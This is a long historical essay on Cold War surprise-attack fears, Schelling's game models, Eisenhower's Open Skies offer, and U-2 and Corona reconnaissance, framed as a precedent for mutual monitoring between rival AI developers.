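# Cold War Reconnaissance Satellites and Open Skies as Precedents for Mutual Monitoring Between AI Rivals

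## Why fear of a surprise attack can lead two rivals to war

Mutual monitoring means that rivals watch each other's military activity, with or without each other's help, so that neither has to guess what the other is preparing. During the 1950s, the United States and the Soviet Union each feared a surprise nuclear attack aimed at destroying much of its ability to strike back. In the 1960s, each photographed the other's territory from satellites, and both came to tolerate this. In 1972 they agreed not to interfere with the satellites that verified their arms treaties, the last of which lapsed in 2026. This history is relevant to artificial intelligence because companies and states racing to build powerful AI systems may also come to fear what a rival is doing out of sight.

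In the 1950s, fear of a surprise attack was itself dangerous because a government that expects an attack has a reason to attack first. Thomas Schelling, an American economist turned nuclear strategist, explained the logic in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), a paper for the RAND Corporation, a research institute funded by the US Air Force. The version reprinted in his book *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) opens with a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly. But the burglar may think the householder is about to shoot, the householder may suspect that the burglar thinks this, and either may shoot first to avoid being shot.

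The nuclear version requires only that surprise carries an advantage and that even a successful surprise attack is worse than no war. Neither side then has any basic reason to attack. Schelling noticed the same structure among business partners who could each run off with the joint funds and gang members who suspect one another of talking to the police.

### Can two rational rivals talk themselves into war?

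Schelling wanted to know whether each side's small temptation to attack first could grow into a large one through rounds of "he thinks we think he'll attack". He first tried writing the rounds as an endless series of probabilities, but gave up because he had no rule for generating the later terms and would have had to guess each one separately.

So he built a game in which each side either attacks or waits. Peace is worth 1 to each side, and a simultaneous attack is worth 0. A successful surprise attack is worth 0.5 to the attacker and −0.5 to the side that waited. He gave each side a fixed chance of attacking even when it should not, whether through irrationality or by accident, and assumed that both sides know both chances. When the chance is the same for both sides, waiting is worth more below 0.5 and attacking is worth more above it. At 0.2, waiting is worth 0.64 on average and attacking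 0.4, so both wait. At 0.8, waiting is worth 0.04 and attacking 0.1, so both attack.

Below that point, fear of the other side's fear adds nothing. If each side can see that the chance of a mad or mistaken attack by the other is too small to justify a first strike, each can also see that the other has no reason to strike early. Above it, the danger from one side alone is enough to make both strike. Schelling got the same all-or-nothing result when he had the two sides move in turn. Rational players can therefore end up in a war that neither wanted, but they do not reach it step by step. Benjamin Wilson's history of the paper, *Keynes Goes Nuclear* (2019), reports that the result disappointed Schelling, who had set out to find a spiral.

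Thomas Schelling found that mutual fear can build on itself when rivals rely on imperfect warning systems. A radar crew can mistake a bomber for a seagull and do nothing, or mistake a seagull for a bomber and set off retaliation for an attack that never came. For a given budget, reducing one kind of error increases the other. A government that grows more afraid will therefore act on weaker evidence, which raises the chance that it attacks by mistake. Its rival then has more to fear and also starts to act on weaker evidence. The risk of war grows even though neither government has decided on war and each adjustment is sensible taken alone.

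Whether the process settles down depends on how strongly each side reacts. As an invented example, suppose each side responds to a one-point rise in the other's chance of attack by raising its own by half a point. Each increase is smaller than the last, and an initial rise of one point on one side ends at about 1.33 points. If each side responds with more than a point, the increases keep growing and the process does not settle. Schelling's condition for settling is that the two reaction rates, multiplied together, come to less than one. Even when the process settles, both sides would be safer with systems that are less quick to react. An agreement to adopt them is hard to enforce, because outsiders cannot see how long a commander will wait to be sure before acting.

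American and Soviet officials both raised this danger in 1958. Wilson recounts that by October 1957 the head of Strategic Air Command, the American nuclear bomber force, was putting as many as a third of his bombers on fifteen-minute alert. In April 1958, Secretary of State John Foster Dulles asked whether the Soviets might mistake bombers responding to a false alarm for a real attack and launch their own weapons. The same month, Soviet foreign minister Andrei Gromyko described how two bomber fleets might sight each other over the Arctic and each conclude that war had begun.

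The reassuring half of Schelling's result probably doesn't carry over very far to real governments, because it assumes that both sides know the underlying dangers, and the superpowers did not. Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2010), in *Conflict and Deterrence under Strategic Risk*, drop that assumption and study rivals who have different information about their situation. In their model, more weapons always help keep the peace when both sides have full information, but when their information differs, a build-up can make peace easier or harder to sustain, depending on how many weapons the rivals already have. Wilson cautions that strategists used Schelling's word "stability" to justify basing plans they had drawn up years before, often without attending to the model behind it. Schelling's model explains how an unwanted war could begin, but it doesn't estimate how likely one was.

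### A worked illustration

The example below is simplified, and its numbers are invented. A side loses nothing if neither side strikes, F if it strikes a rival that was not going to attack, M if both strike, and S if it waits while its rival strikes. Let p be the probability a side assigns to its rival being about to attack.

Waiting costs p × S on average. Striking costs (1 − p) × F + p × M. Striking is therefore the cheaper choice when

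p > F / (F + S − M).

F is the loss from attacking a rival who would have left you alone, and S − M is the extra loss from waiting when the rival attacks. Schelling gives the same condition in a footnote, as a ratio of the losses from these two mistakes.

| Invented case | F | M | S | Strike if p exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 40 | 70 | 100 | 0.57 |
| Secure retaliation on both sides | 80 | 90 | 100 | 0.89 |
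| Good target information makes a first strike cheap | 15 | 70 | 100 | 0.33 |

The middle row describes a secure second strike, meaning a retaliatory force that would survive a first attack and so removes most of the gain from attacking. Striking first is then nearly as bad as being struck first, so a government would prefer to strike first only if it were almost certain that an attack was coming. In the bottom row, the attacker knows where the rival's weapons are and can destroy most of them before the rival can launch them. Attacks on an opponent's weapons, which strategists call counterforce, depend on that kind of knowledge.

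Observation can change both p and the threshold. Suppose a government at the starting point puts the chance of attack at 0.4. It waits, because its estimate is below the threshold by a margin of 0.17. It then obtains photographs of idle airfields and lowers its estimate to 0.2. But suppose the photographs also show where the rival keeps its missiles, as real satellite photographs could. The threshold falls to 0.33, so the margin shrinks to 0.13 even though the government thinks an attack is only half as likely. A later scare that pushed its estimate back to 0.4 would now lead it to strike.

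If the photographed side knows that its weapons would not survive a first strike, it has more reason to expect an attack, and waiting looks worse compared with firing at the same time as the enemy. Lowering M from 70 to 50 in the top row represents the benefit of using weapons before losing them, and reduces that side's threshold from 0.57 to 0.44.

### Striking first and striking sooner

The illustration concerns a pre-emptive strike, in which one side attacks because it believes the other is about to attack. In a preventive strike, the attacker expects the other side to become too strong later and would rather fight now. *Striking First*, a 2006 RAND study, describes the pre-emptive attacker as wanting to fight first rather than second, and the preventive attacker as wanting to fight sooner rather than later.

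The standard case of pre-emption is Israel's attack on Egypt and then Syria in 1967, which it launched to forestall a coordinated assault. *Striking First* calls this arguably the only unambiguously pre-emptive war of the past century. Preventive wars are more common, though still infrequent. In 1914 German leaders went to war partly because they believed industrial growth would soon make Russia too powerful to defeat. Pre-emption also played a part, since Germany, Russia and France all thought the army that moved first would win. The rarity of clear pre-emptive wars should lower estimates of how often mutual fear leads to war. This is less reassuring for nuclear rivals, because there have been few such pairs and a single war between them could be catastrophic.

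Better information can reduce the motive for a pre-emptive strike much more readily than the motive for a preventive one. A government considering a pre-emptive strike needs to know what its rival can do now and whether it is preparing to do it. The weapons already exist and some preparations leave traces, so a government that looks for those traces and finds none has less reason to expect an attack. But visible preparations may be defensive or a bluff, and a force on permanent alert may need no further preparation. Albert Wohlstetter, a RAND strategist, wrote that not even the best reconnaissance equipment "can disclose an intention from 40,000 feet".

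A state that starts a preventive war acts on a forecast that its rival will grow stronger. Accurate information about the rival helps if the forecast is wrong, but if the forecast is right, it may strengthen the case for war. Germany in 1914 had overestimated how fast Russia was developing, so better figures would have weakened its case for war.

### Vulnerable forces and the temptation to hide

Wohlstetter's remark comes from *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (1958), which disputes the common belief that two nuclear arsenals automatically cancel each other out. The journalist Richard Rovere had argued that even if the Soviets had ten thousand warheads and a missile for each, while the Americans had only ten hydrogen bombs and ten obsolete bombers, aggression would still be folly. Wohlstetter replied that the bombers would first have to survive. He put each bomber's chance of surviving an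 attack at around one in a million, even in its own heavily protected shelter. Deterrence depends on the weapons that would be left after an enemy's attack, which a peacetime count does not measure.

Wohlstetter listed six hurdles, all of which a retaliatory force must clear. It has to operate in peacetime at a bearable cost and without accidents, survive the attack, receive the order to retaliate, reach enemy territory, get through the defences there and destroy its targets. The attacker also had a cost advantage. A squadron of heavy bombers might cost $500 million over five years, and a single $16 million missile could destroy it if it was otherwise unprotected. Even after allowing for missiles that fail or miss, Wohlstetter put the attacker's cost advantage at ten to one or better.

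If both sides' forces are vulnerable to a surprise attack, Wohlstetter wrote, the situation is like a gun duel in a Western, where shooting first is the only reasonable hope of surviving. He thought fear of an American attack was one of the things that might make striking first seem less risky to Soviet leaders than waiting. Protecting the forces removes that pressure. It also lets a government wait out an ambiguous alarm, because it could still retaliate after an attack. But protection was hard to achieve, and Wohlstetter conceded that some protective measures, such as high alert and wide dispersal, make accidents more likely.

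Schelling's arithmetic helps explain why weaker powers tend to be secretive. If each attacking missile has an even chance of destroying one of the victim's, an attacker that wants to leave fewer than 100 intact must fire just over 200 missiles against a force of 200, more than 800 against 400, and more than 2,400 against 800. Size alone therefore gives a large force considerable protection. The owner of a small force has to protect it another way, and the cheapest is often to hide it. Secrecy also keeps the enemy from learning how small the force is.

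When the weaker side hides its forces, its rival cannot tell whether they are small or large. If the rival plans for the worst, it will arm and raise its alert, which frightens the weaker side further. If the weaker side comes to believe that an attack is inevitable, hiding may no longer seem enough. *Striking First* observes that a first strike may then look like its only way to make up for its inferiority, and that threats of retaliation do little to restrain a government that already expects to lose everything. Hide-or-strike pressure is the incentive to conceal one's strength or attack first when rivals cannot see each other and striking first gives an advantage. The "dark forest" argument takes this reasoning to an extreme, holding that a civilisation that detects another should strike it at once. *First Attack, Final Offensive* (Dam, 2026) tests that argument for agents that cannot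 know who else is watching.

Some concealment is reassuring, however, because a country whose missile submarines cannot be found has no need to fire them early and can freely admit that they exist. Schelling thought that the United States should search hard for ways to detect submarines, in case the Soviets discovered a method first, while hoping that no such method existed. He doubted that Americans should want to be the only ones with undetectable submarines, because if the Soviets had to worry about an attack on their forces, the United States would have to worry about it too.

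### Why enemies might help each other

In *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization* (1960), Schelling therefore described a new kind of arms control. Contrary to the usual idea of disarmament, it accepted retaliatory forces and tried to make them more secure, less prone to accident and less likely to need hasty use. A country could pursue this with its enemies while still taking its own defence seriously.

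Schelling's book compares the rivals to two distrustful partners who keep separate padlocks on a shared vault. If one cannot afford a padlock, the other should buy it for him, since otherwise they cannot do business. In the same way, a government might gain by paying to improve its enemy's warning system, or by visibly giving up some of its own capacity for surprise. Such help can misfire, because, as Schelling noted, certain technical improvements would lead governments to accept more false alarms. He also considered the objection that two invulnerable forces would merely neutralise each other and leave American allies exposed. He answered that limited retaliation would become a more believable threat once neither side feared an all-out surprise attack, though he did not claim that such a war would be easy to keep limited.

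Schelling proposed judging an inspection system by how well it uncovers what a cheater is hiding and, separately, by how well it lets an honest party prove its honesty. The second test matters most in a crisis, when both sides may badly want to show that they are not attacking and have only hours to do it. He therefore favoured building more inspection capacity than any treaty required, so that it would be ready for a crisis.

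Information that proves peaceful conduct can also help the observer to attack, a problem known as the transparency–security trade-off. An inspector who can confirm that bombers are on the ground also knows when they are exposed to attack. Schelling recalled that hurricane winds had once immobilised an extremely large part of the B-36 fleet, then the main American retaliatory force. An enemy with only a general idea that such things happen could have done little with that knowledge, but one with inspectors at the airfields would have known that it had several days to attack while those bombers were grounded. Schelling thought the trade-off would get worse as missiles became accurate enough to hit anything their owners could locate, because retaliatory forces would then have to rely on movement and concealment to survive.

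## The Open Skies offer of 1955 and its rejection

In the early 1950s, American officials had little evidence for judging whether a Soviet attack was coming. *The Central Intelligence Agency and Overhead Reconnaissance* (Pedlow and Welzenbach, 1992), the CIA's history of its spy planes, reports that by 1949 the Soviet Union had hidden its bombers, missiles, submarines and nuclear weapons plants from outsiders. American planners knew almost as little about the air defences their bombers would face. The United States sent in agents with false papers, but the KGB, the Soviet security service, caught most of them, and Washington gave up the effort in 1954. *Cold War in Space* (Muszyński-Sulima, 2023) reports that the newest American maps of some regions dated from Tsarist times.

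Analysts had to rely on photographs that the German air force had taken during the war and on the memories of prisoners returning from Soviet camps. In 1946 they called a report on Soviet military strength "at best an educated guesswork". American military aircraft also flew through gaps in Soviet radar coverage to photograph whatever they could reach, and one got 450 miles inland. The Soviet government at first only protested, but in 1950 its fighters began attacking aircraft that came near the border. That April they shot down a US Navy patrol plane over the Baltic.

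With so little information, American agencies tended to assume the worst. In October 1950 the CIA warned President Harry Truman that the Soviets were preparing for "major hostilities". Many officials came to believe that the Soviet Union was overtaking the United States in long-range bombers, which they called a "bomber gap", and might soon be able to destroy it in a surprise attack. Some concluded that the United States should fight before that happened. Curtis LeMay, the head of Strategic Air Command, urged the president to consider a first strike and to authorise reconnaissance flights over the Soviet Union before any war began. Truman's journals suggest that he seriously considered striking first while the Soviet Union was still weak.

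Muszyński-Sulima blames much of this talk on faulty intelligence, but that is probably only part of the explanation. Inflated forecasts of Soviet strength made the future look frightening, while the belief that the Soviets were still weak made an early war look winnable. Better intelligence could have reduced the fear and still confirmed that the Soviets were weak at the time.

Dwight Eisenhower, who became president in 1953, wanted to hold down military spending and rely on nuclear deterrence. To defend that policy in Congress, he needed evidence that the country was not exposed to a surprise attack. In 1954 he asked James Killian, the president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to lead a panel of scientists on technical ways to gather it. The panel supported the design that became the U-2, a plane meant to fly above the reach of Soviet defences, and Eisenhower approved it in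 late 1954. He and his scientific advisers feared that losing a military aircraft deep inside Soviet territory could start a war, so he gave the project to the CIA, with civilian pilots. In early 1955 the panel also proposed a reconnaissance satellite.

The US Air Force had a plan of its own, to send cameras across the Soviet Union on balloons. In March 1955 it gave the job to Strategic Air Command. The US government was therefore already preparing to photograph the Soviet Union without its consent when Eisenhower asked for permission that July.

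### What Eisenhower proposed at Geneva

The leaders of the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France met in Geneva in July 1955. On 21 July, in his *Statement on Disarmament Presented at the Geneva Conference* (1955), Eisenhower proposed to the Soviet delegates that their two countries take two steps immediately. Each would give the other a complete blueprint of its military establishments, "from one end of our countries to the other". Each would also provide facilities for the other to photograph its territory from the air, taking as many pictures as it liked and carrying them home to study. The proposal soon became known as Open Skies, a name that negotiators reused for a 1992 treaty on agreed overflights.

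Eisenhower's plan was meant to protect the United States and the Soviet Union against a great surprise attack, and it would not have required either country to give up any weapons. Eisenhower said his experts had found no inspection method that could ensure the elimination of nuclear weapons or establish what a country really spent on arms. Many earlier disarmament proposals had therefore promised more than inspectors could check. He hoped his plan would also lead to a fuller inspection system and then to arms reductions.

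The State Department's *Telegram From the Delegation at the Geneva Conference* records the other leaders' proposals. Nikolai Bulganin, the Soviet premier, wanted limits on the size of armies and a promise by the four powers not to be the first to use nuclear weapons. Anthony Eden, the British prime minister, suggested joint inspection teams for the forces on either side of the line dividing Europe. Edgar Faure of France wanted governments to publish their troop levels and military budgets, with inspectors to check the figures.

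### Did the Americans expect a yes?

The idea came from a panel of advisers that had met at Quantico, Virginia, in June 1955 and recommended free overflights and mutual inspection of military sites. A group of senior officials in Paris recommended it to Eisenhower by telegram on 19 July. The group included Admiral Arthur Radford, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and Nelson Rockefeller, an adviser to the president. They discussed it with Eisenhower at his villa the next evening. Livingston Merchant, a diplomat who was there, recalled in the State Department's notes for that day that nobody argued against the proposal. They debated whether to present it alone or within a longer speech on disarmament.

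Dulles's *Telegram From the Secretary of State to the Department of State*, from that day, supports the view that the offer was propaganda. He wrote that the offer might deprive the Soviets of the advantage they had won with the slogan "ban the bomb", and that military advisers agreed the United States would gain more information than the Soviet Union. The Americans did not consult the British or French beforehand, and Dulles insisted that nobody in Washington should suggest the move was "premeditated and prearranged". Eisenhower later said he had known that the Soviets would never accept.

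But American officials also treated the plan as serious in private. The State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 256th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1955) records a secret meeting a week after the speech. Eisenhower told his advisers that when Khrushchev complained about proposals made only for show, he had looked at Khrushchev and said, "Take me up on my proposal." Eisenhower was also willing to accept some of the Soviet inspection proposals if that would help. Dulles argued against following up the plan as if it were a stunt, and a task force was already working out the details. At the end of August the Americans presented an outline to the United Nations subcommittee on disarmament.

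The two motives were compatible, because the United States would learn what it most wanted to know if the Soviets accepted and would win the public argument if they refused. The July records suggest that Eisenhower would have welcomed Soviet acceptance, though probably few people around him counted on it.

### Why the Soviets refused

Bulganin said politely that the leaders' statements would help in reaching a settlement. Nikita Khrushchev, the head of the Communist Party and the most powerful man in the delegation, gave a different answer at the buffet after the session. In *Memorandum of the Conversation at the Buffet, Palais des Nations, Geneva*, Charles Bohlen (1955), the American ambassador to Moscow, described the reaction as "100 percent negative". Khrushchev said that the plan would only help each side's intelligence services confirm the fragments they already had, and that it would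 leave armaments at their present level or even let them grow.

Eisenhower told Marshal Georgy Zhukov, the Soviet defence minister, that during the war Zhukov would surely have paid many rubles for good aerial photographs of enemy positions. Zhukov and Khrushchev agreed that this was true in wartime. Eisenhower replied that in peacetime the same knowledge would reassure both sides. Both positions were reasonable given the transparency–security trade-off, since photographs that reassure a rival can also help it plan an attack.

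Khrushchev's complaint about disarmament was accurate but gave him little reason to refuse. The plan was meant to prevent a surprise attack, and Eisenhower argued that arms reductions would come more easily once tensions had eased. The two governments never settled whether inspection or disarmament should come first. In 1960, according to the State Department's *Memorandum for the Files*, Khrushchev still insisted that inspection must wait until disarmament was complete.

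He had a better case that the exchange was unequal. Both countries would have granted the same rights, but the Soviet Union would have given up far more secrecy. Soviet intelligence could already learn much of what it wanted to know about the United States from newspapers and travellers, and Muszyński-Sulima notes that the KGB had little trouble infiltrating the American government. The original offer also covered only the two countries' territory, leaving out American bases abroad, from which a surprise attack on the Soviet Union might have come.

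Khrushchev rejected Open Skies mainly for a reason he could not give in public: he feared that the West might be tempted to strike if it learned how weak the Soviet Union really was. His son Sergei writes in *The Day We Shot Down the U-2* (Khrushchev, 2025) that the Soviets' secret was that "they had nothing to hide". Khrushchev had brought home from Geneva a brochure in which Eisenhower's staff showed what aerial cameras could do. Its pictures, taken from six miles up, closed in on a city, then on its houses and cars, and finally on a man reading a newspaper in his courtyard. They convinced Khrushchev that he must keep American planes out.

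Sergei Khrushchev was recalling his father's views long afterwards, but his explanation fits how a government with a small force would be expected to act. It also fits what American leaders had been discussing. Truman had thought about war because the Soviet Union was still weak, and LeMay had asked for reconnaissance flights and a first strike together. The command that would have bombed the Soviet Union was also preparing to photograph it from balloons.

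Some Americans feared that the plan would help the Soviets attack. Time's *Ike's Proposal*, a round-up of press comment, quotes the *Chicago Tribune*'s warning that it would give Soviet planners "precisely the information they most need" for a knockout blow. Senator William Knowland imagined hundreds of Soviet planes dropping nuclear bombs during supposedly peaceful flights. Dulles answered that the number of planes might be quite small. That was a fair reply to Knowland but not to the *Tribune*, since a few planes could still photograph many targets.

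The refusal therefore made sense for the weaker side, but according to Sergei Khrushchev, it led Western governments to conclude that the Soviet Union must be hiding something very dangerous. American estimates of Soviet strength stayed high because the United States had no new information to correct them.

### Control posts in place of aircraft

The Soviets had proposed their own plan against surprise attack in May 1955, and they repeated it on the day of Eisenhower's speech. They wanted inspection posts at large ports, railway junctions, main roads and airfields to watch for an army moving forward. Eisenhower thought this showed a preoccupation with land war, and he told Khrushchev it would take too many inspectors. The posts would have revealed far less about the Soviet interior than aerial photography could. They would also have been a natural precaution for a country that Germany had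 invaded by land fourteen years earlier.

On 19 September Bulganin wrote to Eisenhower with his objections. He agreed that both sides needed safeguards against surprise attack and that Eisenhower was sincere, but he doubted the plan would lead to arms reductions, and he wanted inspection to extend to other countries. Eisenhower was ill, and in his first *Letter to Nikolai Bulganin* (Eisenhower, 1955), sent on 11 October, he postponed a full reply until his doctors allowed it. He hoped the two governments could agree on his plan, though "not as a cure-all", and said he would accept the Soviet ground posts alongside it. A few days earlier the United States had offered to extend aerial inspection to other countries, including those where it had bases. This answered one of Bulganin's objections, but the Soviets still refused.

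In December the United Nations General Assembly voted 56 to 7 to give priority to both the American and the Soviet plans. Bulganin rejected aerial inspection again on 1 February 1956. Eisenhower tried again in March. In this second *Letter to Nikolai Bulganin* (Eisenhower, 1956), he offered to work towards an agreement under which no country would make new nuclear material for weapons, provided that combined air and ground inspection was working well. In August he reminded Bulganin that he had accepted ground inspection on the assumption that the Soviets would accept aerial inspection in return.

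The American concession on bases shows that unequal coverage was not the only obstacle. The Soviets had proposed inspectors themselves, so they accepted the principle of admitting foreigners, but they would not accept an aerial survey of the whole country. Their refusal is what one would expect if they mainly wanted to hide the size and location of their forces.

### The surprise-attack talks of 1958

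By 1958 both countries were developing long-range missiles, which would cut the warning of an attack from hours to minutes. The two governments agreed that their experts should meet in Geneva to study ways of preventing surprise attack. To prepare, the Americans set up the Interagency Working Group on Surprise Attack (1958) under the chemist George Kistiakowsky. Its members included LeMay and Richard Bissell, who ran the U-2 programme at the CIA. In August they reported that observation alone could not greatly reduce the danger, and that even unlimited inspection would not have "decisive value".

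The United States had been promoting the idea for three years by the time of this judgement. Inspectors might notice preparations for a bomber attack, but missiles could be launched with very little notice, and any warning signs would be increasingly ambiguous. The working group considered an agreement to make missiles slower to launch, so that inspectors would have more time to raise the alarm. But it thought such an agreement would be extremely complicated to monitor and would give an advantage to a side that secretly broke it.

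The report therefore recommended considering limits on the forces themselves as well as inspection. If neither side had enough missiles to destroy the other's retaliatory forces, a surprise attack would gain little. Inspectors would have to search freely on the ground and from the air to make sure neither side was hiding extra missiles. Even then, each country would have to protect its own retaliatory forces. The working group wanted to make a surprise attack "as unrewarding as possible", which is close to what Wohlstetter and Schelling were arguing at the same time.

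Observation could still help. If someone launched a missile by mistake, for example, a government that could see no other preparations for war would be less likely to order a massive counterattack. Inspection zones might also help prevent smaller, local attacks and build some confidence. But the working group warned that an agreement could give Americans a false sense of security and lead them to neglect their defences, and that the same effect among the allies could weaken alliances such as NATO. It also thought, as Dulles had in 1955, that the United States would probably gain more than the Soviet Union from any balanced exchange of access.

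The working group expected trouble at Geneva. In dealings with the Soviets, the United States had generally taken "surprise attack measures" to mean inspection, whereas the Soviets wanted to discuss the weapons. Soviet proposals included restricting bomber flights, closing American bases overseas, creating a zone without nuclear weapons in Central Europe, and reducing or abolishing long-range missiles. The report said that talks confined to inspection were unlikely to deal effectively with the danger of surprise attack.

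The conference met late in 1958 and ended without agreement. According to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume III*, the experts made progress on technical questions, but the Soviets resisted inspection of their military sites and would not limit the discussion to observation. Kistiakowsky wrote to Eisenhower afterwards that inspection was not enough, because nobody could monitor missile submarines. The Western side accepted that future talks would have to cover disarmament too.

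Soviet secrecy was only one reason for the failure. The Americans had come to discuss inspection but not limits on weapons, although their own experts had told them that inspection alone would achieve little. The Soviets wanted limits but resisted the inspection needed to check them. Several of the limits they proposed would have mainly constrained the United States, which depended on bombers and overseas bases.

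### Watching without consent

American balloons and U-2 aircraft had been photographing the Soviet Union for almost three years by the time the experts met. Open Skies would have been cooperative monitoring, which depends on the observed country's permission. These flights were unilateral monitoring, which needs no help from the observed country, and they entered Soviet airspace illegally.

The balloon project, codenamed Genetrix, began in January 1956. The RAND Corporation had designed it, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note*, because the United States had few photographs of the Soviet bloc. Over about four weeks, crews in Western Europe and Turkey released 516 balloons, which were supposed to drift east across the Soviet Union. Aircraft over the Pacific would catch the cameras as they came down by parachute. Officially, the balloons were studying the weather.

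Roughly nine in ten of the balloons never delivered their cameras. Winds carried many away from the most important areas, and Soviet fighters shot others down. Muszyński-Sulima counts 54 recovered, 34 of them with useful photographs, while The Space Review gives 44 and 32. The CIA account reprinted in *Giebelstadt, West Germany* gives 46 recovered, of which four had malfunctioned, eight had taken nothing of value and 34 had worked. Those 34 produced more than 13,000 exposures, mostly of Siberia and northern China.

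The Soviets collected fallen balloons and cameras and displayed them to the world's press in Moscow. Eisenhower decided the photographs were not worth the irritation and stopped the project in February. Bulganin had sent his second refusal of Open Skies on February 1, while the balloons were still flying. The flights are unlikely to have helped Eisenhower persuade him that the Americans wanted photographs only for reassurance.

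The U-2 first flew over the Soviet Union that July. The CIA had hoped that Soviet radar would barely detect it, but Soviet crews tracked the plane and Moscow protested. Eisenhower then required his personal permission for any further flight. Sergei Khrushchev recalls that his father worried most that the plane might be carrying an atomic bomb, a fear similar to Knowland's about Soviet planes. The aircraft designer Andrei Tupolev reassured him that a plane able to fly so high could carry little more than a camera.

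In November 1956 the CIA cut its estimates of Soviet production of the Bison, a long-range bomber, based on U-2 photographs. Belief in a bomber gap began to fade inside the government, but officials could not tell Congress why. *Metz, France*, another page from the collection that reprints the CIA's account of the balloons, describes the suspicion that followed. Some members of Congress thought the Air Force had exaggerated the old estimates to get more money, while others thought the White House had lowered the new ones to save money. The photographs reassured the few people who saw them, but they were much less useful in public debate because the government had to keep them secret.

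These flights also provide a rough test of Khrushchev's fear in 1955. When American leaders learned that the Soviet bomber force was smaller than they had thought, they lowered their estimates and did not attack. That suggests he overestimated the danger of being seen, at least while Eisenhower was president. But about two dozen flights gave the Americans a much less complete list of targets than blueprints and unlimited photography would have, and Khrushchev could not know in advance how they would use such a list.

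Khrushchev also disliked complaining about flights he could not stop, because a protest revealed his weakness. When he visited Eisenhower at Camp David in September 1959, he did not mention them. His son Sergei thinks Eisenhower may have taken this silence to mean that Khrushchev had come to accept the flights. By then, Soviet air defence units were receiving missiles that could reach the U-2.

On 1 May 1960 one of those missiles brought down a U-2 near Sverdlovsk, deep inside the Soviet Union. The pilot, Francis Gary Powers, was photographing missile and nuclear sites on a flight from Pakistan to Norway. After destroying his plane, Soviet crews kept firing in the confusion and killed one of their own pilots. American officials, who did not know that Powers was alive, said that a weather plane had strayed off course. On 7 May Khrushchev announced that he had the pilot and a confession, according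 to Stanford University's *U-2 Incident Wrecks Paris Summit Meeting*.

Leaders of the four powers were due to meet in Paris later that month. On 15 May Khrushchev told the French president, Charles de Gaulle, that the flights were acts of aggression and that the United States must condemn them and punish those responsible. De Gaulle replied that espionage had become unavoidable, according to a summary in the University of Maryland Digital Archive. The summit collapsed, and Eisenhower forbade any further U-2 flights over the Soviet Union.

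## How satellites ended the missile gap and came to be tolerated, 1960–1967

By the time Eisenhower stopped the U-2 flights in May 1960, Americans were arguing about missiles more than bombers. The Soviet Union had tested a missile that could reach the United States, but nobody in Washington knew how many it had deployed or where. *Corona* (Greer 1973), a formerly secret CIA history, describes how widely the intelligence agencies disagreed. The supposed Soviet lead in these missiles, known as the "missile gap", had become an issue in that year's presidential election.

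A replacement for the U-2 was almost ready. In early 1958 Eisenhower had approved a plan to separate the most promising part of a slow Air Force satellite project and have the CIA and the Air Force run it together, under the codename Corona. Officials pretended to cancel the work, which infuriated the contractors, and then revived it in secret. They told the public the launches were part of a scientific programme called Discoverer. One early flight, which ended in the Pacific, carried four mice to support the story.

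### How a Corona satellite worked

A rocket launched south from California put the satellite into a polar orbit about 100 nautical miles up. Because the Earth turned beneath it, each pass covered a different strip of ground. The first successful flight crossed closed territory on seven of its 17 orbits.

Early plans called for a satellite that spun for stability, with the camera scanning as it turned. Richard Bissell of the CIA chose a satellite that always pointed at the Earth, a harder design that promised sharper pictures. Sensors tracked the horizon, and small gas jets corrected any tilt. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Corona Comes in From the Cold* (1995), the camera had a 24-inch focal length and swept through 70 degrees across the direction of flight. A mechanism compensated for the satellite's forward motion, which would otherwise have blurred the pictures.

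Eisenhower's scientific advisers doubted that any radio link of the time could send down enough detail, so the film itself had to come back. The satellite flew with its film capsule facing backwards. At the end of the mission it tipped the capsule down by 60 degrees and released it. A one-second error in the timing of the release could shift the landing point by five miles. Small rockets spun the capsule to hold its direction, and a larger rocket slowed it until it fell out of orbit. The capsule then stopped spinning, dropped its rocket and heat shield, and opened its parachutes. Near Hawaii an aircraft flew over the parachute, snagged it with a hook and winched the capsule aboard. If the aircraft missed, the capsule could float until a helicopter reached it.

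Between February 1959 and June 1960 the programme launched twelve rockets and recovered no film. Some satellites never reached orbit. In others the film tore in the vacuum and jammed the camera, until Eastman Kodak replaced the film's acetate base with polyester. A programming mistake sent one capsule down near Spitsbergen, in the Norwegian Arctic. The first film came back on 19 August 1960, 110 days after the Soviets shot down Powers.

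According to *CORONA*, a summary by the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs American spy satellites, that first batch of film was 3,000 feet long and covered 1.65 million square miles of Soviet territory. The U-2 had covered about a million in four years. Analysts found 64 airfields and 26 new anti-aircraft missile sites. But the pictures were coarse, and an object had to be about 40 feet across to show up. Later cameras reduced this to between five and seven feet, and by the programme's end in 1972 a satellite could stay up for 19 days.

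The Space Review's *Arms control and satellites* explains that the early satellites stayed in orbit for about a day, and that developing the film and getting it to Washington could take several more days. This delay mattered little for counting missile sites, which took around two years to build, but it made Corona useless for warning of an attack under way. The United States used separate missile-warning satellites for that. Cloud could also block the cameras' view. Muszyński-Sulima notes that it hid Cuba from a satellite launched on 29 September 1962, when the Soviets were installing missiles there.

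Corona could find a missile site but often could not show what the missile could do. In 1963 the United States added a second satellite, Gambit, which took pictures about as detailed as the U-2's, but of far fewer places. Corona searched the Soviet Union, and Gambit then photographed selected targets in enough detail for analysts to work out a missile's range or how much a bomber could carry. By 1968 analysts trusted the combined coverage enough to state that the Soviets had started no new intercontinental missile complexes in the past year.

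### How the missile gap disappeared

The American agencies set out their joint view of Soviet forces in National Intelligence Estimates, in which any agency could record its dissent. In the August 1960 estimate, published as the State Department's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid–1965*, they admitted that they could not positively identify any operational launch site away from the Soviet test range. They therefore relied partly on judgments about what Soviet planners might want and how fast Soviet industry might work. The CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961) records what each agency had expected for mid-1961.

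The table combines these figures with those from the next two estimates, the CIA's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961) from June and the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961) from September. All figures are for intercontinental missile launchers.

| Date of estimate | Main figure for 1961 | Army and Navy | Air Force | Main forecast for mid-1963 |
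|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 1960 | 150 | 50 | 200 | 400 |
| June 1961 | 50–100 | A few at most | At least 120 | 150–300 |
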